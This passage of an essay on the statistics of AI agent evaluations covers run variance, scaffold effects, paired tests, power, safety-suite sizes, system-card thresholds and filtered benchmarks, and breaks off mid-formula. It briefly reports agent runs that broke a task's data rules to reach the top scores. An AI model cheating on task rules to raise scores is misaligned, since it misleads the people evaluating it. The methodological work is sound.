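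*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in depth, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The study ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. This is strong evidence about run variation on that task, but a single task can't show which pairing is better at machine learning in general.

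Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs by power analysis. At their median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. This calculation applies only to the fixed-set question.

### Hardware, time limits and scaffolds

Rerunning tasks under identical conditions can't measure how those conditions affect scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, limits the memory and time for each task. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 commercial models five times with these limits and five times without. They summarise the gain from lifting the limits as 5 to 10 points, but their detailed results range from less than 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 12 points for GPT-5.2. Most of the gain came from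 a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time.

Because the gain is uneven, the limits can also affect the ranking. With the limits, GPT-5.2 scored 6 points below its coding variant, GPT-5.2-codex, but without them it scored 1 point above the variant.

Anthropic ran the same set under six hardware configurations and found a 6-point gap in scores between the least and most generous, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious crashes. Larger allowances let agents solve tasks they could not solve before, so the choice of hardware partly determines what the evaluation measures. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its resources, and version 4.0 gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

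Estimates of the effect of scaffolds vary widely. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring that found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. On the 15 customer-service tasks, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points.

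Some of this disagreement arises because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed about 96% of their tasks in every scaffold, which left their scores little room to change. The 27-point difference is also only four of 15 tasks, and an identical rerun had already changed the score by two tasks. That scaffold effect is probably still real, because one scaffold gave the lowest score, or close to it, across the models tested. Changing the scaffold can clearly change a score by more than the gap between leading models, but the effect on one model doesn't reliably predict the effect on another.

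### At least one pass, or all passes

When a model attempts each task several times, an evaluator can count the results in more than one way. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, averaged over tasks. The all-k-succeed measure, often written pass^k, is the chance that every one of them does. For a task with pass probability p, these are

at least one pass in k runs: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

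k passes in k runs: pᵏ

Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task m times, where m is at least k, and count the passes, c. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard estimates, which are based on drawing k of the m recorded runs at random. Pass@k is the average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), and the all-k measure is the average of C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

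The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model C always passes 15 of the 40 tasks and never passes the other 25.

| | One run | At least one pass in five | Five passes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| Model C | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

C is slightly ahead on single runs, far behind on pass@5 and far ahead on the all-five measure. A is better if a user can check answers easily, for instance with a program that verifies proofs, because it will eventually solve more of the tasks, but C is better if nobody will check the work.

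Real agents can be as erratic as model A. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, passed 34.4% of tasks on a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, a stronger model, passed 63.5% on a single run, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% in all five. The largest gain from one attempt to five in any configuration was 24.9 points, so one model's pass@5 score is not comparable to another's single-run score.

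Gupta and colleagues report pass@1 and pass@2 for 17 models on Deep-SWE, a set of 113 large programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores higher than the older GPT-5.5 on one attempt (77.7% to 74.5%) but lower on two (81.9% to 85.0%). Neither gap is large for a set of 113 tasks. The difference in consistency is more convincing, since a second attempt adds 4.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10.5 for GPT-5.5.

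The gain from a second attempt also lets a reader work out both variance components from two published percentages. For each task, pass@2 minus pass@1 is 1 − (1 − p)² − p, which simplifies to p(1 − p), and the average of this over tasks is W. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.3% and 80.7% on Deep-SWE, so W is about 0.064, and B is 0.743 × 0.257 − 0.064, or about 0.127. With five runs of each task, the 95% interval should be about ±2.1 points for the fixed-set question and ±6.9 for the population question. Gupta and colleagues give ±3.6, the result of treating all 565 runs as independent. That interval is too wide for the fixed-set question and much too narrow for the population question.

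### Publishing the best of five evaluations

Suppose a developer runs the forty-task evaluation five times and publishes the highest score. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Model A's score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points over reruns of the same tasks, so the published score would be about 5 points too high, or 40% instead of 35%. With ten runs, it would be about 7 points too high.

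Reporting the highest of five overall scores is different from reporting pass@5, which takes the best result separately for each task. Pass@5 gives A 49% and is a legitimate measure if the developer labels it. The highest overall score looks like an ordinary single-run score, so readers cannot detect the selection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. In the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, one configuration of Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% on a large set of 500 tasks, and its best run reached 26.4%.

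Rerunning only the failures also inflates a score. Repeating every failed attempt once would turn a single-run score into pass@2, which is 43.5% for A. Repeating a random tenth of the failures would add a little under 1 point. In their scaffold study, Dan and colleagues repeated only attempts that had run out of time or crashed without a passing grade. They applied this rule equally to every combination, but it helps slow or crash-prone combinations most.

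Choosing the best run can select for cheating as well as luck. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka still recommend that teams make several attempts, reject those that break the rules and keep the best of the rest, because this gives them a better program to use. With three attempts, the gain was about 0.008. But the best attempt's score measures the program the team will use, and is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on its next attempt.

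### Generalizability theory

Researchers in education faced the same problem when schools began to replace long multiple-choice tests with a few hands-on tasks. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (1993), Shavelson, Baxter and Gao found that the choice of tasks was the main source of error in pupils' mathematics and science scores, and that a reliable score needed many tasks. Medical educators call this pattern case specificity. How well a candidate handles one patient only weakly predicts how well they will handle the next, so examiners prefer many short cases to a few long ones.

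Such findings come from generalizability theory, which extends the split into B and W to any number of sources of variation. The analyst first names the object of measurement, such as a pupil or a model. The facets are the other conditions that could have been different, such as tasks, graders, occasions or scaffolds. The analyst then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from each interaction, such as when some models do unusually well on some tasks or in some scaffolds.

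Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the formula for ranking models on one benchmark. If every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds,

reliability = M / ( M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(ts) )

Here M is the variance between models, MT the variance from the interaction of models with tasks, MS the variance from the interaction of models with scaffolds, and R the remaining variance, including chance variation between runs. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Task difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because a task that is equally hard for every model leaves their ranking unchanged. An analyst who knows these components can predict the reliability of untried designs. This is called a decision study.

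Dan and colleagues report that tasks account for 31.7% of the variance in passes and failures, models for 2.65%, scaffolds for 0.29%, the interaction of models and scaffolds for 0.36%, and the remainder for 65.0%. In a small decision study based on these shares, forty tasks with one scaffold and one run per task would rank the models with a reliability of about 0.57. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly 215 tasks, and even unlimited tasks would reach only 0.88, because the interaction between models and the scaffold would remain. The 2.65% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three models, so these results are more useful as an illustration than as a plan.

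The remaining 65% also mixes two sources of variation. A model may be consistently good at a task that other models fail, or it may have been lucky once, and a single run of each model on each task can't separate the two. Tests of people nearly always have this limitation because, as Wang notes, people can't forget their previous thoughts and attempt a problem afresh. A language model can, so evaluators can use repeated runs to separate consistent ability from luck.

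Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks, several with 33 to 50 tasks. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 when they measured a fixed combination of model and scaffold, but fell to between 0.15 and 0.84 when they measured the model alone, across scaffolds. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability for the model alone by at most about 0.10, because most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. For ranking models over a broad range of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

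A benchmark with a reliability of 0.94 may still be a poor guide for choosing between two leading models. The coefficient depends on how much the models differ, so a leaderboard that includes both weak and strong models will have a high reliability even if chance decides the order of the top five. Restricting the same benchmark to models of similar ability would reduce M and therefore the reliability.

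Estimates from a few models can be too uncertain to use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested at most six models on four safety benchmarks in four scaffolds and found a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The low estimate fits the paper's other finding that a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark, but the interval is wide enough that the ranking of models could be nearly useless or fairly good.

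### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The classical calculations work best when every model attempts every task in every scaffold equally often. Agent evaluations are rarely that balanced, and many analysts now use hierarchical Bayesian models instead. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues), a framework and software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides such models for both question sets and agent evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points.

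A typical model of this kind treats each run as a biased coin toss. The log-odds of a pass (the logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure) are a sum of effects:

log-odds of a pass = overall average + model effect + task effect + scaffold effect + interactions

The analyst assumes that the task effects come from a common normal distribution of unknown width, and makes the same assumption for the other effects. The software then estimates all the effects and widths together, with an interval for each width. The widths play the same role as the variance components in generalizability theory. Hardy and colleagues use a model of this form. The model can also give each family of tasks its own effect, which accounts for correlated results within the family.

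The common curve lets the model use results from other tasks to estimate the pass probability on each one. Suppose an analyst knew the mixture of A's pass probabilities but not which task had which probability. After a single failure on a task, the raw estimate of A's pass probability is 0%, but the mixture implies 13%, because some failures are bad luck on tasks that A often passes. After a single pass, the raw estimate is 100%, but the mixture implies 76%. A hierarchical model makes this correction while estimating the mixture from the data, and the correction shrinks as a task accumulates more runs.

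With few tasks or scaffolds, the estimated widths depend heavily on the prior. Two scaffolds provide only one difference from which to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general, so an analyst should check whether other reasonable priors give similar answers. Hardy and colleagues add that priors can't replace missing comparisons. If every developer tests its own model only in its own scaffold, the software will still print separate estimates for models and scaffolds, but there is no information in the data to separate the two effects.

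## Comparing models, testing thresholds and planning the number of tasks

Suppose a newer model, B, attempts the same 40 tasks as model A, once each, and passes 20 to A's 14, a lead of 15 percentage points. A test that treats the two scores as independent wastes information, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the set's makers happened to pick unusually hard tasks, both scores would fall and the gap between them would barely change. Comparing the models task by task removes this shared part of the uncertainty.

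### Twelve tasks out of forty

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 11 | 3 |
| A fails | 9 | 17 |

On 28 of the tasks the two results match, which gives no information about which model is better. All the evidence comes from the twelve discordant tasks, the ones that one model passes and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often twelve such tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to three, in either direction:

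p = 2 × ( C(12,9) + C(12,10) + C(12,11) + C(12,12) ) / 2¹² = 2 × 299 / 4096 = 0.146

Two equally good models would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. With twelve discordant tasks, B would need to win at least ten for a p-value below 0.05. A lead of six tasks would be significant only if B passed six tasks that A failed and A passed none that B failed (p = 0.031). Readers can't run this test from the two overall scores alone, which is a good reason to publish results for every task.

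A common shortcut is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum and look up the result on the normal curve. Here it gives 6/√12 = 1.73 and a p-value of 0.083, which is too low because there are so few tasks. Chandrahas's software package uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks.

The same counts give a confidence interval for the gap. On each task, B's result minus A's is 1, −1 or 0. The variance of that difference is the share of discordant tasks minus the squared gap, or 0.30 − 0.15² = 0.2775. The standard error is √(0.2775/40), or 8.3 points, compared with 10.9 points if the analyst ignores the pairing. The paired 95% interval runs from about −1 to 31 points and the unpaired one from about −6 to 36. For model comparisons, Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two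 models' results, which is 0.42 here.

Task families weaken this test, as they do the others. If B's nine wins all came from two families, they would be closer to two independent wins than to nine.

### No significant difference is not a tie

A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that B is better than A or that they are equally good. The interval includes both a slight lead for A and a 31-point lead for B.

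To show that two models are about equally good, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, say 10 points. The test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is 10 points or more in either direction. Evaluators usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. For A and B the upper end of that interval is about 29 points, well above 10, so the test does not show that they are equivalent.

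The equivalence test would have failed even if the twelve discordant tasks had split six to six, giving the models identical scores. The 90% interval would still have extended 14 points either way, beyond the 10-point margin. At this rate of discordance, the test needs about 260 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal models are within 10 points of each other. When a developer writes that a new model "performs similarly" to an old one on forty tasks, the set is usually too small to support the claim.

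### How many tasks to commission

An evaluator planning a comparison has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and guess the share of discordant tasks, d, preferably from earlier models' results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula, which for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power is

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

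The paired formula requires 97 tasks to detect a difference between 35% and 50% when 30% of tasks are discordant, and a slightly more exact version requires 103. An unpaired comparison replaces d − δ² with the sum of the two models' variances, 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.4775, which raises the requirement to about 170 tasks per model. Kotawala compared the two formulas for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many tasks. Pairing reduces the number of tasks more when the models' results are more strongly correlated.

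With only forty tasks, the exact McNemar test would detect a true 15-point lead in about 31% of repetitions.

For planning, it helps to turn the formula round and ask what a set of a given size could detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages, publishes such a table for its own size at a stricter 1% significance level. It has only about 26 items per language, and a pair of models that disagree on a quarter of them would need a 34-point gap, so the benchmark doesn't rank models by language. At the usual 5% level, the smallest detectable difference is approximately 2.8 × √(d/n):

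| Tasks | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 20 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 500 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The first entry is "none" because the gap between two models can't exceed the share of tasks on which they differ. If they differ on four of forty tasks, the gap isn't significant even if B solves all four.

Repeated runs can also reduce the number of tasks needed. Chance in A's runs contributes 0.085 of the 0.2775 variance in the difference between A and B. If B's runs vary equally, chance contributes 0.17 altogether, and running each model five times on every task would reduce that to 0.034. The number of tasks needed to detect a 15-point difference would then fall from about 100 to about 50. The evaluator would compare each task's average scores, since the McNemar test works only with passes and failures. Miller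 gives a similar example with 198 questions, in which ten runs instead of one reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Kotawala warns against taking a sample-size formula for one proportion and multiplying it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. This shortcut omits the second model's variance, so it gives only half the number of tasks needed. For A and B it gives 49 tasks instead of 97, and an evaluator who used 49 would have a roughly even chance of missing the difference.

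Another mistake is to calculate power after the evaluation from the observed gap. This "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. It is always about 50% for a result that just reaches p = 0.05.

### Significant gaps are too large on average

Low power also distorts the differences that an evaluation detects. On forty tasks with twelve discordant ones, B's lead is significant only if it is at least eight tasks, or 20 points. If the true lead is 15 points, B reaches significance only when chance adds at least 5 points, so a published significant lead overstates the true one.

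Suppose B's true lead is 15 points, 30% of tasks are discordant on average, and many evaluators each test the models on their own forty tasks. B is significantly ahead in 31% of the evaluations, and its average lead in those is 24 points. If the true lead is 5 points instead, about 5% of the evaluations show a significant difference. B's average lead when it is significantly ahead is then 23 points, more than four times its true lead, and A is ahead in about one in twenty of the significant results.

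The significant leads are almost the same size in the two cases, 24 and 23 points, although one true lead is three times the other. A reader who sees only a significant result from a small set therefore learns little about how much better the model is. With 100 tasks and a true lead of 15 points, the average significant lead would be about 17 points, because most repetitions would reach significance without much luck.

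The measured gap between models is even more likely to be exaggerated when developers run many small evaluations and publish only those with a clear winner. The best check is to compare the models again on new tasks, where the gap will probably be smaller.

### Neighbours on a leaderboard

SWE-bench publishes task-by-task results for most of its submissions, which makes paired tests possible. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the exact McNemar test to the thirty best submissions on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. None of the 29 pairs adjacent in rank differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The typical pair was one task apart in total, with 61 tasks that only one of the two solved. A lead would have had to be about 16 tasks, or 3 percentage points, to be significant.

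Agents with equal scores can solve different tasks. The top two submissions both solved 396 tasks, but each solved 18 that the other failed.

The result is partly due to comparing neighbouring submissions. The top thirty are within 8.8 points of one another, so neighbours are on average only 0.3 points apart, which is too close for any set of 500 tasks to separate. When Liu and colleagues tested all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 had p-values below 0.05. On a larger SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Leaving aside its faulty tasks, SWE-bench Verified can therefore distinguish good agents from somewhat worse ones, but its exact ranks near the top mean very little. Each submission also had only one scored run, so a rerun could reorder the list.

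Removing the easy and impossible tasks doesn't help to separate the leading models. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair was significantly different. This is because the McNemar test already uses only the tasks on which two models disagree. To separate the leaders, a benchmark needs new tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't, with one model succeeding more often on them. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the existing kind.

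Testing many pairs also means that some will differ significantly by luck. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. It reduces the 194 significant pairs to 41. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the 45 pairs within the top ten and required a lead of at least 2 points and an interval that excluded zero. Only six pairs met that standard, and when the intervals were widened to hold for all 45 pairs at once, none did.

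Results outside programming look similar. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports paired tests for twelve neighbouring pairs of models on 413 legal questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%, with 52 discordant questions favouring Claude and 39 favouring GPT (p = 0.17). Only two pairs differed significantly, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.006, and the second would not remain significant after a Holm correction for twelve tests. *Legal Research Bench* concludes that the results support tiers of models but not a strict order. Tiers are a fair summary, provided readers don't take models in the same tier to be equal, since none of these studies tested equivalence.

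### Rare harms

Many safety evaluations count harmful responses to a fixed list of prompts, and the developer hopes to show that a new model gives fewer of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculated the power of eight published suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited suites, has 520 prompts and 22.6% power. On those prompts, the older model would give about five harmful responses and the improved model two or three, a difference that chance could easily hide. Reaching 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per model.

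These figures mainly reflect the size of the suites, because Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight, although XSTest measures whether models refuse safe requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. At a harm rate of 8%, half the suites have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate. The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, but many suites contain groups of near-identical prompts, so their real power is probably lower.

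A suite that is too small to detect a change in the harm rate can still show that the rate is low. If a model gives no harmful responses to about 300 prompts, the rule of three puts its harm rate below 1%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If it gives none to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the one-sided upper limit is 0.57%. A developer with that result would have good evidence that the model's harm rate on prompts of this kind is below 1%, but could not use the same suite to show that the rate had halved since the last model.

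### One success and no successes

A single verified success shows that a model can do a task, but forty failures don't show that it can't, because it may succeed on the next attempt. Zero passes only put an upper limit on the model's success rate, and that limit applies only to the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluators used. Kaur recommends checking an elicitation procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure rarely elicits the capability from that model, its failure with another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

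Some thresholds use this asymmetry. One of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4.6 tests whether the model can design DNA for any of ten pathogens that gets past the screening used by gene synthesis companies. The model reaches the high-concern threshold if it gets past every screening method for even one pathogen. This rule is sensible for a danger that needs to happen only once, because an average over the ten pathogens could hide a single success. However, no success on ten independent cases would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 26% on other cases.

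When the question is how often something happens, though, one success can count in the model's favour. Kaur compares a 1% harm rate with a 0.5% rate over 520 prompts. A single harmful response is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful response weakly favours the higher one, raising its odds against the lower one by a factor of about 1.5. Evaluators should decide in advance whether a threshold concerns possibility or frequency, since the same result can have opposite implications.

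### Fourteen passes against a limit of 50%

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can pass half of all tasks like the forty. If model A's true pass rate were exactly 50%, the probability of it passing 14 or fewer of the forty would be 0.04. The probability of a result at least six passes above or below 20 would be 0.08. The one-sided figure of 0.04 is appropriate only if the developer chose a one-sided test before seeing the result.

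A more important choice is which side has to provide the evidence. The developer could require evidence that the model is below the limit, could simply compare the score with 50%, or could add safeguards only after evidence that the model is above it. On forty tasks with one run each, these rules have very different error rates:

| The developer omits the extra safeguards if the model passes | Chance of omitting them for a model at 60% | Chance of adding them for a model at 35% |
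|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer (evidence that it is below) | 0.1% | 43% |
| 19 or fewer (score below 50%) | 7% | 4% |
| 25 or fewer (no evidence that it is above) | 68% | less than 0.1% |

The last rule follows the usual scientific convention of presuming no effect until the data show one. Applied to a danger threshold, this gives developers an incentive to run small evaluations, because running fewer tasks makes them less likely to find evidence that a model is dangerous. Under the first rule, a small set makes a safe model less likely to pass, and the developer can improve its chances by running more tasks.

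The best rule depends on how bad each of the two errors would be, so a significance level can't determine it. If the developer initially treats all pass rates as equally likely, 14 passes in 40 leave a 3% chance that A's true rate is above 50%. Adding the safeguards is then better if missing a dangerous model would be more than about 33 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the developer could omit the safeguards only after 12 passes or fewer.

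Kaur derives the same kind of rule for a clean safety result. If a regulator starts out thinking two harm rates are equally likely, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the result has to lower the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of 100. Telling a 1% harm rate from half that rate takes 915 prompts without a failure. For 0.1% it takes about 9,200, and for 0.01% about 92,000. How much worse an unsafe release is than a delay is a matter of judgement, but stating the ratio lets others see how much evidence a decision needed.

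### Two system cards from February 2026

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, apply thresholds to very small sets of tasks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a checkpoint for the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The test uses 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that people estimated would take over an hour, and the threshold is an average pass rate of 50% over ten trials, or 22.5 tasks. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 tasks, and Anthropic reported it as below the threshold. Ten whole-number scores can't average 21.24, so the number of scored trials was probably not ten for every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.7 on the same test, according to its system card, and Anthropic reported it as below the threshold too.

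Neither card gives a confidence interval for these averages, but we can estimate one. If variation between runs resembles the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the full 500 tasks, the standard error of an average over ten reruns of the 45 tasks is about 0.7 tasks. Opus 4.6's average is then 1.8 standard errors below the limit, and Sonnet 4.6's is 1.1 below. This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 solves fewer than half of these particular tasks on average, and weak evidence that Sonnet 4.6 does.

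The checkpoint, however, covers a wide range of work, so the 45 tasks have to be treated as a sample of that work. Even if the models' pass probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of tasks alone would give a standard error of 4.3 points, and the scores are only 2.8 and 1.8 points below 50%. The results are therefore compatible with true pass rates well above the limit. If three of the 45 tasks were impossible, both models would already average above 50% on the rest. But tasks of just over an hour are probably easier than the checkpoint's two-to-eight-hour work, so a score near 50% may overstate a model's ability at that work. The average is also a loose measure of the stated requirement, which is to complete a majority of tasks "reliably", because a model could average 50% without passing any task reliably.

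This result had little practical effect because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that the checkpoint calls for. A higher threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, mattered more. The rule for one set of research tasks rightly put the burden on showing that the model lacked this ability. A score below 0.6 would rule the ability out, and a higher score would lead to closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Anthropic found that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

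As a sample, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17% of similar staff holding the opposite view. Five of the 16 initially answered that replacement was likely or already possible, and Anthropic reported no such belief only after contacting those five to clarify their views. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of the five never directly answered the question as intended. Following up only on the alarming answers can only lower their count. METR also points out that the most reassuring answer on the form was a chance of "<50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, a large risk would have remained possible.

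METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this conclusion on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate by itself. Anthropic acknowledged in both cards that the models were in a "gray zone" where a clean rule-out was difficult.

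By June 2026, Anthropic was comparing models instead. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, it concluded that the model had not reached the automated research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A consistent ranking across several evaluations is better evidence than a score slightly below a limit on one of them. But the ranking shows that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold only if Mythos 5 is too, so any doubt about Mythos 5 also applies to Sonnet 5.

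## When tasks were kept because earlier models failed them

The calculations so far assume that nobody looked at the models' results before choosing the tasks. But the makers of many hard sets run existing models on a pool of candidate tasks and keep mainly the ones those models fail, because a set that models already pass leaves no room to measure improvement. A model used to select tasks in this way is called a filter model. Its score on the finished set is usually a poor guide to its score on the whole pool, and an even worse baseline for judging newer models.

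### Four filtering rules

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* an automatic check that each question had to pass before submission. Questions with an image went to four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), and text-only questions went to those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer stayed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could stay if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 logged attempts left about 13,000 questions for human reviewers.

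MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 four-option questions. According to Li, its makers removed the questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that this first filter removed more than half of the questions in business, history and psychology, and 225 of the 454 in biology.

BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. One of several selection criteria was that fewer than half of a panel of models solved the task.

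ZeroBench takes this selection furthest. Its 100 questions about images were filtered to be "impossible" for the leading models of the time. *ZeroBench* reports tests of 20 models and a best score at release of 0%, both on single runs and on the measure that requires passing all five attempts at a question. A year later, the best scores were 6% for passing all five attempts and 19% for passing at least one. Only the 6% has a matching figure from the release.

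### Why the same model does better on a rerun

Suppose a pool has 1,000 candidate tasks. A filter model has an 80% chance of passing each of the 500 easier tasks and a 20% chance of passing each of the 500 harder ones. It attempts each task once, and the benchmark makers keep the tasks it fails, which on average are 100 easier tasks and 400 harder ones. The model's recorded score on those 500 tasks is 0% because the makers kept only tasks it failed. If it attempts them again, it passes about 80 of the easier tasks and 80 of the harder ones, a pass rate of 32%.

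A model rerun on tasks it failed will on average score higher even if its ability hasn't changed, because some of the failures were bad luck that doesn't carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. When cases are selected for an extreme result, measuring them again will on average give a less extreme one. For example, pupils picked for extra lessons after one bad test would tend to do better on the next test even without the lessons.

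The model passed all 500 rejected tasks on the recorded run but would pass only about 340 of them, or 68%, on a rerun. This drop offsets the gain on the kept tasks, so the model's pass rate over the whole pool stays at 50%.

If the makers keep only tasks that the model fails r times in a row, then

expected pass rate on a fresh run = average of p(1 − p)ʳ ÷ average of (1 − p)ʳ

p is the model's pass probability on a task, and both averages are over the whole pool. Keeping only tasks that the model failed three times leaves about 4 easier tasks and 256 harder ones, and the model passes about 21% of these on a fresh run. Requiring more failures can't reduce this rate below 20%, the model's pass probability on the harder tasks. Requiring one failure from each of three models with identical pass probabilities would have the same effect as requiring three failures from one model.

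When a task is kept after one failure, the numerator is W, the average variance between runs of the same task, and the denominator is one minus the average pass probability, so a reader can calculate the result from a published pass@1 and pass@2. Based on its Deep-SWE scores, GPT-5.5 would pass about 41% of the tasks it failed on one run if it attempted them a second time. The figure is about 25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19% for GPT-6 Astra. A hard subset built from one run of GPT-5.5 would contain about 29 of the 113 tasks, and the model's recorded score of zero would greatly understate its ability on them.

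The upper limits for a score of zero don't apply to such a set. If the filter model passed none of 40 kept tasks, the one-sided limit would imply that it passes at most 7.2% of tasks like these, but in the example the true figure is 32%. Paired tests can also show a significant improvement when the model hasn't changed. On a rerun of the 40 tasks, the same model would pass about 13, and an exact McNemar test comparing the rerun with the recorded run would give a p-value of 0.0002.

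Letting question writers revise a question and try again makes it more likely to get through the filter by chance, whereas requiring several failures makes this less likely. Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to change details, such as the number of answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If each version of a question has a 50% chance of being failed by all the filter models, at least one of three versions will get through 88% of the time.

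### What a newer model appears to gain

Developers often show a new model's score next to those of older models, and some of the older ones may have been filter models. How well the new model does on the kept tasks depends on how good it is and on whether it finds the same tasks hard:

new model's expected score on the kept tasks = its average over the pool − C ÷ (1 − the filter model's average)

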